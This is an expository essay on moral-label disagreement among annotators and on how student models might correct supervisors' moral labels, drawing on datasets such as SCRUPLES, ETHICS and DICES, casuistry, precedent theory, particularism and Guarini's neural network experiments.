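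It is unclear how many assumptions are enough. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples teach an algorithm what a bias is, and it can then use everything people have written about biases. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong's example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. Formally, this effect is very similar to a matter of taste. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect the two differently.

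Today's language models were trained on much of that writing, which makes the optimistic scenario more plausible than it was in 2020. Even so, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. It is natural to count a moral label as mistaken if the supervisor would withdraw it on reflection, but doing so means choosing considered judgment as the standard.

### Disagreement from missing facts

Two people with the same values can label a case differently because the description leaves something out. "I broke into a building" sounds wrong, but Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues point out in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (2020) that the speaker might be a firefighter saving someone inside. Each reader may be right about the case they imagined. The remedy is to write a fuller description rather than count more votes on the original one.

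The largest collection of such judgments discussed here comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,766 of these anecdotes, with 626,714 verdicts from other users. In one, the poster shut the door on a salesperson who had not yet spoken. A friend called this rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

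Voters choose among five verdicts. In a subset of 2,500 anecdotes, individual votes divided as follows:

| Verdict | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
| Everybody is wrong | 4.8% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

The 2.1 percent figure probably understates how often facts are missing, because a voter who guesses at a missing fact gives an ordinary verdict. In the salesperson's case, for instance, readers would probably assume nobody had asked for the visit.

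The problem affects students too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) use the same five categories for posts from early 2025. They note that language models judge a dilemma as presented and cannot look into missing context. A friend hearing about the brother's loan could ask whether he has stopped gambling. If half the annotators assume he has and half assume he hasn't, their labels describe two different cases, but a student trained on those labels gets the same text for both.

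### Disagreement with oneself

People also give different verdicts on the same case at different times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge six dilemmas in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save five, and to judge them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The final sample was 288 people, nearly all British.

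On average, 49 percent of ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, meaning the person now gave the opposite verdict. The reversal rate ranged from 8 percent on one dilemma to 20 percent on another. Fifty-four percent of participants reversed at least one verdict, so the reversals did not come from a few erratic people. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings followed the first exactly.

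Reversals set a minimum for the error rate even if nobody knows the right label. When someone gives opposite verdicts on the same act, at least one is wrong by any standard that gives the act a single, fixed right label. So if 14 percent of pairs contain a reversal, at least 7 percent of all the judgments are mistaken. The true figure could be much higher, because people can also give the same wrong verdict both times.

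A reversal would be less worrying if the person had found a good reason to change their mind, but most of the reversals look like wavering. In a third round that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran with 241 of the participants, changes made in the second round tended not to last, and the odds of a reversal were about five times as high when the person had already reversed once. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they made less than a fifth of the reversals.

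The correlation was not unusually low, even though sacrificial dilemmas are especially hard and people may take an online survey less seriously than a real decision. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list earlier retests of moral questionnaires with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, and Helzer and colleagues had found 0.66 for dilemmas.

Random wavering does relatively little harm to a student, since correct labels on similar cases can outweigh it. It is a bigger problem when considered judgment is the standard for which label is right. If someone changes their verdict on the same dilemma every week, further reflection might settle their view, or there might be no settled judgment for the student to predict.

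### Disagreement about values

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the facts and never wavered. The best data on such disagreement come from ratings of chatbot safety, which overlap with moral judgments but also cover matters such as misinformation and endorsing brands. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 ratings for each conversation. About 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

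The company's safety experts labeled the conversations too, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34 percent of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse happened on 4 percent. If the experts are the supervisor, their error rate is 34 percent when judged by the crowd's majority and zero when judged by their own labels. A student that learned to agree with the crowd would change those 34 percent of labels, and whether the changes count as corrections or errors depends on which group is treated as right.

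Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from different ethnic and age groups to compare them. White raters agreed with one another most and multiracial raters least by two measures, one of which was the share choosing the most popular answer. But by a third measure, Latine raters agreed most. The groups differed in how much their members agreed, although the ranking depends on the measure. These results don't show how far one group's values differ from another's, because they concern only agreement within groups.

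A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations and raters from India and the United States. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behavior, includes this part and gives an example in which a person tells a chatbot that they are fine, and it replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Some people might find this reply considerate and others might find it cold, and more facts might not lead them to agree.

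Still, not all the disagreement can be attributed to values. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error, badly designed questions and poor examples. A better study would ask people for a verdict, supply the facts they found missing and ask them again some weeks later. Disagreement that remained after both steps would be much stronger evidence of different values. Neither the forum votes nor the safety ratings were collected this way.

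### How divided moral verdicts are compared with other labels

Annotators disagree on almost any task, so split votes count against moral labels only if they are more common than on other tasks. Lourie and colleagues developed a way to estimate how divided a community is from a small number of votes, because half of their anecdotes have eight votes or fewer, too few to show reliably what thousands of people think.

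Their method treats the votes on an anecdote as a random sample from the community. For each anecdote there are five unknown shares, the proportions of the community that favor each verdict. These shares vary from one anecdote to another, and the method assumes that they follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing random sets of proportions that add up to 1. In symbols,

shares ~ Dirichlet(α), votes ~ Multinomial(shares, number of votes)

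where α is a set of five positive numbers, estimated from all the anecdotes together. In practice, α works like a few extra votes added to each anecdote. Suppose these come to two votes in total, divided in the same proportions as votes overall. For the salesperson, the community's estimated share for "the other person is wrong" is then (7 + 2 × 0.544) / (7 + 2), or about 90 percent, even though all seven actual votes went that way.

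Lourie and colleagues then estimated how well an ideal predictor would do if it knew every anecdote's true shares. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, this predictor would reach 0.707, while humans scored 0.490. So a student could fall well short of a perfect score without making any avoidable mistake. Part of the ideal predictor's shortfall, however, comes from the small samples, because the answer key is whichever verdict got the most votes, and a handful of voters may not favor the same verdict as the whole community.

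A second score, cross-entropy, compares predicted shares with actual votes, and lower is better. Giving all five verdicts equal shares scores 1.609, while the ideal predictor would score 0.742. The ideal predictor would score zero if everyone agreed on every anecdote. A vote split of 79, 12, 5, 3 and 1 percent on every anecdote would give an ideal score of about 0.742, and two randomly chosen voters would then agree 64 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide to how much voters agree, since some anecdotes are surely much more divisive than others.

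Some of the disagreement on the forum may come from the categories themselves, since two people can agree about what everyone did and still differ over whether to call it "the author is wrong" or "everybody is wrong". Two of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's annotators used the same five categories for a task that required no moral judgment. They read 100 replies in which language models gave advice and recorded which verdict each one expressed. They agreed on 66.1 percent, and on 88.7 percent when they only had to say whether the advice blamed the narrator. The sample contained more ambiguous replies than usual, so agreement on typical replies would probably be higher.

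Annotators also often disagree in natural language inference, where they decide whether one sentence follows from another. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which concluded that differences of opinion there are a basic part of the task and not just noise. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't make moral labels unusual, and these comparisons are too limited to show whether annotators disagree more about morality. A clearer difference is that researchers can often reduce disputes about inference by defining "follows from" more exactly, whereas defining "wrong" more strictly would mean taking a side in the moral dispute.

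Lourie and colleagues also apply the Dirichlet distribution to a model's predictions. When an ordinary classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, it could be predicting that people are evenly divided, or that they agree but either verdict is equally likely. Their version outputs a positive number for each verdict, which separates these cases. With two verdicts, outputs of 50 and 50 represent a confident prediction of an even split, while 0.1 and 0.1 mean that nearly everyone probably agrees one way or the other. Both give an average of 0.5. The distinction matters for correction because more labels may improve a student's prediction when the answer is uncertain, but a correct prediction of an even split doesn't need correcting.

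### How the ETHICS dataset removes disagreement

Many experiments avoid the problem by using only cases on which people agree. Hendrycks and colleagues took this approach when they built ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense cases, paid workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

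Five other workers then labeled each of these scenarios, and a scenario stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed. The same rule applied to the examples about justice and duties. For virtues, all three annotators had to agree on whether a character trait fitted the scenario. For well-being, seven workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were, and a majority had to confirm each ranking.

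The longer commonsense cases come from the same Reddit forum as Scruples. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a post if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent of them were for the same verdict. They counted a comment's upvotes as votes, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted the comments themselves.

One of the two rules is much stricter than the other. Suppose 60 percent of people would call the refusal to lend money "not wrong", and five workers label it independently. The chance that all five say "not wrong" is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, and the chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.259, for a total of 0.337. The same calculation for "wrong" gives 0.087, so the case has a 42 percent chance of staying in the dataset. If it stays, the chance that it has the minority label is 0.087 / 0.424, or about one in five.

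| Split of opinion | Passes four of five | Minority label among those that pass | Passes 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 98% | under 0.01% | 62% |
| 90/10 | 92% | 0.05% | 6% |
| 80/20 | 74% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 60/40 | 42% | 21% | practically never |

The figures assume that votes are independent and that any four matching labels are enough. Forum users can see earlier comments, so their votes are probably not fully independent, and the stricter rule may let through more divisive cases than the table shows.

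The number of divisive cases that remain depends on the number at the start. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 candidate scenarios have a 95/5 split and the other 200 have a 60/40 split. About 782 of the first group and 85 of the second pass the four-of-five rule, so the share of divisive cases falls from 20 percent to 10 percent. About 17 of the 867 survivors carry the minority label. These are only 2 percent of the labels, but nearly all of them are on divisive cases. A student that gives the majority verdict on these 17 scenarios will be marked wrong each time.

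The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, but their labels also match judgments from elsewhere reasonably well. When ten workers in India relabeled each short commonsense test case, their majority verdict matched the dataset's label 93.9 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. But the cases had already been filtered for agreement, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the two groups would agree on divisive ones.

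A benchmark filtered for high agreement is good for testing whether a student can correct mistakes at all. If 95 percent of people agree on a case, the majority verdict is close to the label distribution and probably matches most people's considered judgment, so measured errors mean much the same whichever of these three standards we use. Agreement is weaker evidence of what an ideal judge would decide or what is morally true, because filtering doesn't remove mistakes that nearly all annotators share.

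Filtering also makes it hard to estimate how often similar cases have different right labels. Annotators are more likely to split over acts near the line between wrong and permissible, so removing split votes probably removes many boundary cases. But Hendrycks and colleagues also added pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words and have opposite labels. The share of boundary cases in ETHICS therefore reflects how they built it, and it could be higher or lower than the share among the moral questions people face.

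Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark includes about 1,000 forum stories on which the vote was between 40 and 60 percent. They left these stories unlabeled and used them to test whether models can recognize disagreement. The brother's loan would belong in that set. Researchers could measure the split more precisely by asking another thousand people about the loan, but they would still have to choose a standard for which answer is right before they could say whether the student had corrected its supervisor.

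## Deciding which moral cases are alike

To apply the correction bound, we need a measure of similarity even if we have settled which labels are right, because the measure determines which cases are neighbors. For film reviews, Lang and colleagues could use paraphrases, which keep the meaning and nearly always the right label. Moral cases can resemble each other in many more ways, and whether labels change smoothly or suddenly depends on which similarities we count.

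### Three stories and three measures

Consider three short stories:

- **Joyride:** Leo took his neighbor's car keys to go joyriding.
- **Drunk driver:** Leo took his neighbor's car keys to stop him driving drunk.
- **Hospital:** A teenager hot-wired a stranger's van to rush a bleeding child to hospital.

Most people would call the joyride wrong and the other two acts not wrong.

The joyride and drunk driver stories are the most alike in wording. Together they use 13 different words, seven of which appear in both. The only word either shares with the hospital story is "to".

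A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, and two texts are close if their numbers are similar. Which texts are close depends on what the model has learned. A model that sorts texts mainly by topic might put the joyride close to the hospital story, because both are about taking a vehicle. Another model might place the stories differently, so researchers have to measure how close they are for each student.

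If we go by morally relevant features, the drunk driver case and the hospital case are the most alike. In both, someone interferes with another person's property to prevent serious injury, whereas Leo goes joyriding for fun.

| Measure | Closest pair | Right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Joyride and drunk driver | Different |
| Representation sorted by topic | Joyride and hospital | Different |
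| Moral features | Drunk driver and hospital | Same |

So we can't say how often moral verdicts change between similar cases until we choose a measure of similarity. For error correction, that choice is partly constrained, because the bound also requires the student to treat neighbors alike. A student that can tell fun from rescue won't give two stories the same label just because they share most of their words. Neighborhoods are therefore most naturally defined by the student's own representation, and much depends on how closely that representation follows moral features.

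### Moral likeness without circularity

The moral measure does best here partly because we picked "prevents serious injury" as the feature that matters when we already knew which acts we wanted to excuse. All three stories involve taking something without the owner's consent, so a measure based on consent would treat them as alike. Someone who worries about paternalism might also separate the drunk driver story from the hospital story, because Leo overrides his neighbor partly for the neighbor's own good, while the van's owner gains nothing from the theft.

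At the extreme, two cases count as alike exactly when they deserve the same verdict. All wrong acts are then neighbors again, and smoothness is trivial because neighbors deserve the same verdict whatever morality is like.

But moral likeness doesn't have to mean having the same verdict. In a 1971 article on abortion, the philosopher Judith Thomson imagined that music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, considers someone who thought that walking away was permissible and the abortion was not, but is persuaded by this argument. This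 person sees that the cases are alike while still judging them differently, and changes their mind for that reason. They couldn't do this if likeness meant having the same verdict, because they would have to change their verdict before they could see the cases as alike.

Cases that deserve the same verdict can be morally very different. Guarini describes a large man who is stuck in the only exit of a cave, trapping many people behind him. In one version, they can save themselves only by killing him. In another, they have to wound him badly, and in a third, they only have to ask him to try a bit harder. Someone might find all three acts permissible and still think that killing him is much more like wounding him than like asking him to try harder.

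We can therefore compare cases by the reasons for and against each act, and leave open how the reasons balance out. This is still a moral measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a reason, but it doesn't guarantee that cases with very similar reasons will have the same verdict. To guard against circularity, researchers could ask one group of people how alike pairs of cases are and a different group for the verdicts. If the second group usually gave the same verdict on both cases in a pair that the first group rated as alike, that would be a real finding. The safeguard is only partial, since the raters' unspoken verdicts may influence their ratings.

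Even a good measure of likeness works only for some purposes. Guarini compares likeness to trust: it can make sense to trust a brilliant surgeon to operate on your heart but not to trust them as a romantic partner. Rissland (2006) likewise wrote that AI researchers need to understand which types of similarity suit which concepts and contexts. A measure that works for deciding whether an act was wrong may be a poor guide to how much blame the person deserves.

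### Casuistry

*Casuistry* is the practice of resolving a moral question by comparing it with cases whose answers are clear. It flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries but later gained a bad reputation. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a United States commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members often agreed about particular cases but gave different principles as their reasons.

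A casuist begins with a *paradigm case*, one whose verdict hardly anyone disputes. The paradigm creates a presumption that similar cases deserve the same verdict. Someone who wants a different verdict has to rebut the presumption by pointing to a circumstance that differs in the new case, such as who acted, why, by what means or with what result. Casuists typically added complications to the paradigm one at a time, and they became less confident in their verdicts as they moved away from it.

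When Leo takes his drunk neighbor's keys, the obvious paradigm is theft, in which someone takes another person's property for their own use. This paradigm creates a presumption that Leo acted wrongly. Three circumstances count against that presumption: Leo has no use for the keys, his neighbor is about to endanger people's lives, and the neighbor can have the keys back in the morning.

A better paradigm is a case from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who lent it to you while sane and asks for it back after going mad. Everyone in the conversation agrees that you should not. As in Leo's case, someone keeps property from its owner while the owner is dangerous. The cases still differ, because Leo takes the keys rather than merely holding on to them, and a drunk man may be less dangerous than a madman with a weapon. A casuist would probably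 conclude that these differences don't matter when lives are at stake. The verdict is then "not wrong", but only in these circumstances. If Leo could easily have driven his neighbor home, or if he kept the keys for a week, the presumption against taking them would apply again.

Jonsen and Toulmin acknowledge that the method runs into trouble when a case fits its paradigm only loosely, or when two paradigms conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives an example of such a conflict. During the German occupation of France, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French forces in England. There are clear cases in which a son should look after his mother and clear cases in which a citizen should fight an occupier. The student's case is close to both, and neither presumption rebuts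 the other.

A more general objection is that analogy can be used to justify any verdict. Blaise Pascal made this objection famous in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), a satire on Jesuit casuists. One of his targets was the "direction of intention", the doctrine that a man could kill over an insult with a clear conscience if he meant to defend his honor and not to take revenge. A casuist who chooses a suitable paradigm case and interprets the circumstances ingeniously enough can make a killing in a duel resemble self-defense.

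Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed bad casuistry rather than a defect in the method. A critic can answer a forced analogy with a better one, and can point out that someone defending himself against a sword has no other way to stay alive, whereas an insulted man can go home. A casuist who stretches the paradigm to excuse killing over an insult would also have to excuse many other killings that he would not want to excuse.

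This is a good reply if people agree on the paradigms and someone is there to object. It is less reassuring for a student model, because nobody inspects the analogies implicit in its internal representation. If the student places the duel near self-defense, it can learn a supervisor's lenient label without any visible conflict with its other judgments. Casuistry still suggests that supervision is most valuable on paradigm cases, because a correct label there supports the right verdict on every nearby case, while a wrong one can mislead the student about the whole region.

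### Precedent gives an ordering, not a distance

Courts face the same problem. The philosopher John Horty and researchers in AI and law have developed a formal model of how past decisions constrain later ones, which Horty set out in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). In the simplest version, each case is a list of *factors*, and a given factor favors the same side in every case. A past decision binds a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

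For moral cases, the two sides can be "wrong" and "not wrong". Let *W* be the set of factors that count toward "wrong" in a case and *N* the set that count toward "not wrong". If the precedent *P* got the verdict "wrong", a new case *X* must get the same verdict when

W(P) ⊆ W(X) and N(X) ⊆ N(P)

The new case must contain everything that made the old act wrong, and no excuse that the old case lacked. Suppose that in the old case someone broke a promise because they were tired, this cost a friend money, and the verdict was "wrong".

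| New case | Factors for "wrong" | Factors for "not wrong" | Differences from precedent | Does the precedent bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Broken promise, friend lost money, no warning | Tired | 1 | Yes |
| Rescue | Broken promise, friend lost money | Tired, saved a life | 1 | No |
| No loss | Broken promise | Tired | 1 | No |
| Repeat offender | Broken promise, friend lost money, no warning, lied about it, had done it before | None | 4 | Yes |

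The number of differences between a case and the precedent is a poor guide to whether the precedent binds that case. The repeat offender differs from the precedent in four factors and must get the same verdict, while the rescue differs in one and need not. Giving some factors more weight than others would not turn this relation into a distance, because a distance is the same in both directions and one case can bind another without being bound by it. The precedent binds the no-warning case, but a verdict of "wrong" in the no-warning case would not bind the precedent, which has one fewer factor supporting that verdict.

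The ordering is also partial. If two cases each have an aggravating factor that the other lacks, neither is at least as strong as the other, so a precedent about one doesn't settle the other case.

Horty's fuller version gives more weight to a court's reasons. Suppose the court said the broken promise alone outweighed being tired. The decision then also binds the case in which the friend lost nothing, because that case contains the stated reason and no new excuse. It still doesn't bind the rescue case, which a later court can distinguish by pointing to the saved life.

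This model handles the ten broken promises much better than a vote among neighbors does. The nine promises that people broke out of laziness don't bind the one that someone broke to save a life, and adding more of them wouldn't change that. The ordering can also expose mistakes. If the lists of factors are complete and a supervisor labels the precedent "wrong" but the case without warning "not wrong", at least one label must be a mistake. If the supervisor has also labeled many other, weaker cases "wrong", the mistake is probably the label on the case without warning.

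But Lang and colleagues' theorem can't use this relation directly, because its neighborhoods have to be symmetric. If a student's representation records only how close two cases are, it also loses track of which case is stronger. To respect precedent, the student would have to represent the direction in which each factor counts. The model also assumes that each factor has such a direction, which some philosophers deny.

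### Features that change sides

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines moral particularism as the view that moral principles play no part in determining whether an act is right. Whether it is right depends on how the morally relevant features combine in the particular situation. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third.

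A sudden change of verdict doesn't show that any feature has switched from counting for an act to counting against it, or the reverse. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) describes how we might learn about a broken promise in stages. We first hear only that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge the act right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. The verdict changes twice, but every feature could count in the same direction throughout. The broken promise would always count against the act. The life saved would outweigh it, and the deaths would then outweigh the life saved.

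Dancy needs cases in which the same feature counts for an act in one situation and against it in another. Simon Kirchin, quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, gives the example of a young child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share might be cruel. It might be kind if the aim is to protect the child's teeth, but if someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing might be kinder after all. Likewise, Tsu (2012) notes in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that keeping a promise may not be right if the promised act was immoral. A particularist can say that such a promise gives no reason at all to keep it.

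Someone who believes in stable reasons can often redescribe these examples. Perhaps denying a child a pleasure always counts against an act, but protecting the child's health outweighs it. Guarini's cave example supports this kind of redescription in one case. If the need to save everyone canceled the moral weight of killing the trapped man, killing him would be morally similar to asking him to try harder, because nothing would count against either act. Most of us don't find them similar at all, which suggests that the man's death still counts against killing him, even if saving the others outweighs it. The cave example doesn't help with the immoral promise, where it is hard to find even a small reason to keep one's word.

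Guarini defends a middle position, in which a feature counts in the same direction whenever it counts, but other features can change how much it matters. For example, planning makes it worse when a bank robber kills someone, but in a war of self-defense, careful planning may make killing less bad by keeping it within ethical limits. Certain conditions can also stop a feature from counting at all, as when someone fails to keep a promise because keeping it has become impossible. This position allows a lot of variation between cases and is still compatible with the rule that killing counts against an act.

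Dancy's view is a bigger problem for a student in its extreme form than in its moderate one. In the extreme form, no feature has any tendency to count one way or the other outside its particular context. Guarini objects that people then couldn't generalize from old cases to new ones and would have to store every verdict separately. With only 20 features that are each present or absent, there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and a label on one would give no information about the rest. Dancy's own view is more moderate and allows a feature to have a default direction that the context can reverse. On that view, a student's neighborhoods would work for ordinary cases but fail wherever the student's representation doesn't capture a reversal.

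Factors that can favor different sides in different cases are a bigger problem for the precedent model than for the student. Adding such a factor to a case may weaken the verdict it used to support, so a past decision can't safely bind even a case that looks stronger. The student is a neural network, so it doesn't need each factor to always favor the same side. It can learn that two features together count differently from each alone, if it is trained on enough examples of the combination.

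### Does morality lack a pattern?

A broader objection concerns everything a moral word applies to. John McDowell argued in 1981 that if we describe all cruel acts, for example, in non-moral terms, there may be no way to say in those terms what they have in common. This is the *shapelessness* thesis. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen also quotes, suggests that someone might be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt or forgetting to ask a friend to a party. A painful medical procedure isn't cruel, although it may hurt more than any of these. McDowell concluded that someone who didn't already understand the word might be unable to work out which new acts it applies to.

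If this is true, nobody could list non-moral features, measure how alike two cases are by how many of these features they share, and expect the resulting groups to match the moral verdicts exactly.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that the cases we correctly call "right" must have something in common. In Tsu's account of their argument, people learn a word such as "right" or "game" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new cases. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which the learners have picked up. This can be a set of features, of which each case has at least one. Suppose there are only four games, and the first two share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share a third. No feature is common to all four games, but each game has at least one of the three features. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call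 this a disjunctive commonality.

They add that moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like. People who accept abortion but oppose infanticide, for example, have to explain how the two differ. If the acts we call right had no natural properties in common, it would be hard to believe that we apply the word so consistently to them and only to them.

Tsu offers several other explanations of how people learn such words. If the common pattern is enormously complex, as it would have to be for "right", it is unclear how people with limited minds could learn it. We may instead learn from typical examples. People recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one, which makes sense if they compare new animals with a typical bird rather than look for a feature common to all birds. Or we may learn defaults, as proposed by Horty, who also modeled precedent. For example,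 we assume that a bird flies until we learn that it is a penguin.

Tsu also draws on McDowell's own explanation, that a shared way of responding to things unifies a moral concept. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers would recognize this as filial piety, while someone from elsewhere might watch several performances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why the term applies.

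These alternatives weaken the claim that there must be a common feature, but they don't show that learners can manage without any regularity. Typical examples, defaults and shared responses all give a learner something to carry over to new cases. Even on McDowell's explanation, a language model has plenty to learn, because a pattern in how people respond will also be present in what they write. Unlike an outsider who sees only the non-moral facts, a model that has read millions of descriptions of cruelty has seen people use the word in many of them. But it also learns people's prejudices from the same writing.

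Tsu's most important objection here is that, without a measure of similarity, it means nothing to claim that we apply one word only to naturally similar things. Jadeite and nephrite are minerals with different structures and chemical compositions, but we call both of them jade. They are very different by one measure and quite similar by another. Until Jackson, Pettit and Smith specify and defend a measure, Tsu argues, we can't tell whether shapelessness conflicts with their principle. The neighborhood explanation of error correction also needs a measure, but one is somewhat easier to specify and defend in this case, because researchers can measure distances inside a given student.

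Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with morality. It may be impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain. Biologists may have to define some body structures in terms of other structures, because an animal can develop the same structure even without a gene that normally helps build it. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red". So if we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel", that may just be the usual difficulty of defining words.

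Väyrynen also observes that nobody has argued directly for shapelessness. McDowell claimed only that it was possible, and Kirchin that it may be true for all we know. Moral words seem to go beyond any non-moral description, but this shows at most that we can't reduce them to other words. That is fairly good news for a student. Image classifiers learn to recognize horses without a definition, so the lack of a definition for "wrong" is no reason to expect a student to fail to learn it.

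The dispute about shapelessness is only loosely connected to the smoothness that error correction needs. Labels are smooth when neighboring cases have the same correct label, which can happen even if no feature runs through the whole category. In the example of the four games, each game resembles the next, and that may be all a student needs to correct a wrong label on one of them. A category can also have a simple pattern and no smoothness. Children learn the definition of even numbers from a few examples, but on the number line the nearest neighbors of every even number are odd. So even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that moral words have a learnable pattern, moral labels could still change suddenly between neighboring cases. If McDowell is right, labels could still be smooth in the representation of a student that has learned to use moral words.

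### What Guarini's networks learned

Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini tested the idea by training small networks to classify moral cases. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that an early network learned from 22 cases, such as "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved", and then did fairly well on 38 others. But unless Jack and Jill performed matching acts in the training cases, the network could become biased toward one of them and treat the sex of the person acting as part of what made cases alike.

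People often reconsider a moral judgment by contrasting the case with another that differs in one important respect. Either the difference justifies a different verdict, or one of the verdicts has to change. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, found that a network could plausibly classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was "more problematic". Wallach adds that the network couldn't derive a principle or give a reason for its answers. Reclassification is relevant to error correction because a student that improves on its supervisor must also reach verdicts that differ from those it was given. But the student does this by fitting many labels at once, rather than by noticing and resolving an inconsistency.

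A later network, the Moral Case Classifier, processes a case one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with some combination of six possible motives and eight possible consequences. A layer of 24 units builds up an internal representation of the case as the phrases come in, and a single output unit classifies it as permissible or impermissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. Training went much better when the network also had to classify each case before it was complete.

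The network arranged all 326 cases in an orderly way as a by-product of learning the verdicts, although nobody had told it which cases were alike. Guarini found that along the direction in which the internal representations varied most, permissible cases lay on one side and impermissible ones on the other. Cases with more features such as killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally lay further toward the impermissible side, while self-defense or relief from extreme suffering moved a case the other way. Other directions corresponded to particular reasons, such as freedom from an imposed burden.

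Guarini used Thomson's argument to examine this space more closely. In the training labels, letting someone die to free oneself from an imposed burden was permissible, as in the violinist case, but killing someone for the same purpose was impermissible. One of the killings resembled the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy after rape. Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network called this impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But in its internal representation, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

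The result depends on how one measures distance. Guarini used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which compares a case with the average of a group and takes into account how spread out the group is:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here *x* is the list of numbers representing the case, *m* is the group's average and *S* describes how the group varies in each direction. Suppose a case lies four units from the average of each of two groups. If members of the first group typically lie four units from their average in that direction, and members of the second typically lie one unit from theirs, the case is typical of the first group and an extreme outlier in the second. Guarini knows of no evidence that people judge moral likeness this way and is open to using other measures.

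To find out what produced the mismatch, Guarini tested the features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" alone, a case it had not been trained on, as impermissible. When a meaningless signal replaced the killing, it classified a case that resulted in freedom from a burden as permissible. So killing counted against an act and freedom from a burden counted in its favor. Guarini attributes the mismatch to freedom outweighing killing in the connections that form the internal representation, while killing outweighs freedom in the connections that turn this representation into a verdict. The training set had four cases of killing for freedom and four of allowing death for freedom, so uneven numbers of examples don't explain the result.

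Guarini takes this as evidence against the view that a case contributes only as an indivisible whole. If killing to escape a burden had no separable parts, it would be hard to explain why adding either part moves a case in a predictable direction. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he also doubts that Dancy's view can explain how cases can be more or less alike. His argument is reasonable as an account of the network, but it is weak evidence about morality. Guarini chose the phrases and the labels, so the network may contain stable reasons simply because the training cases did.

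The mismatched case is the most interesting result for error correction. Suppose a supervisor had labeled it "impermissible", and a method relabeled each case to match the group it was closer to. The method would change this label to "permissible". Someone persuaded by Thomson would say the method had corrected a mistake, while someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die would say it had erased a true exception. The internal distances are the same whichever of them is right, so we can't use those distances to decide between the two views.

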